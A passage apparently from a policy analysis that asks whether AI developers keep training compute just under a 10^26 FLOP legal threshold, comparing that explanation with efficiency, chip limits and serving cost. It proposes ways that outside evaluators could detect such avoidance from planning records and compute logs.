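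Threshold avoidance also has to compete with three more ordinary explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Where the totals should fall | If the threshold dropped to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the threshold | Final versions just under 10^26 | New models planned slightly above 10^25 would shrink |
| Efficient training | Anywhere, with less compute needed for the same ability each year | No change |
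| Limited chips | Higher after new data centres open | No change |
| Product cost | In groups, with the cheap and fast models lowest | No change |

A simple lack of chips can't explain an Anthropic training run that falls below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or around 1.25 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than two and a half days. But Anthropic also needed chips for customers and experiments, and it was paying high prices for extra short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it had good reason to keep final runs small even without a legal threshold at 10^26.

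The cost of running these models for millions of users probably matters too. It can raise or lower total training compute, because developers often choose a small model that is cheap to run and train it on far more data.

Internal records could answer most of this question. Developers usually plan how the learning rate will fall over a set number of tokens, so a run stopped early leaves an unfinished schedule, unlike one that was always meant to be small. Drafts of the plan would show whether the target changed after the lawyers saw it, and compute logs would show whether developers had moved work into categories the law doesn't count. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could ask for the planned and actual compute of every model since SB 53 passed, and publish how many ended within 10% of the threshold without revealing any model's total.
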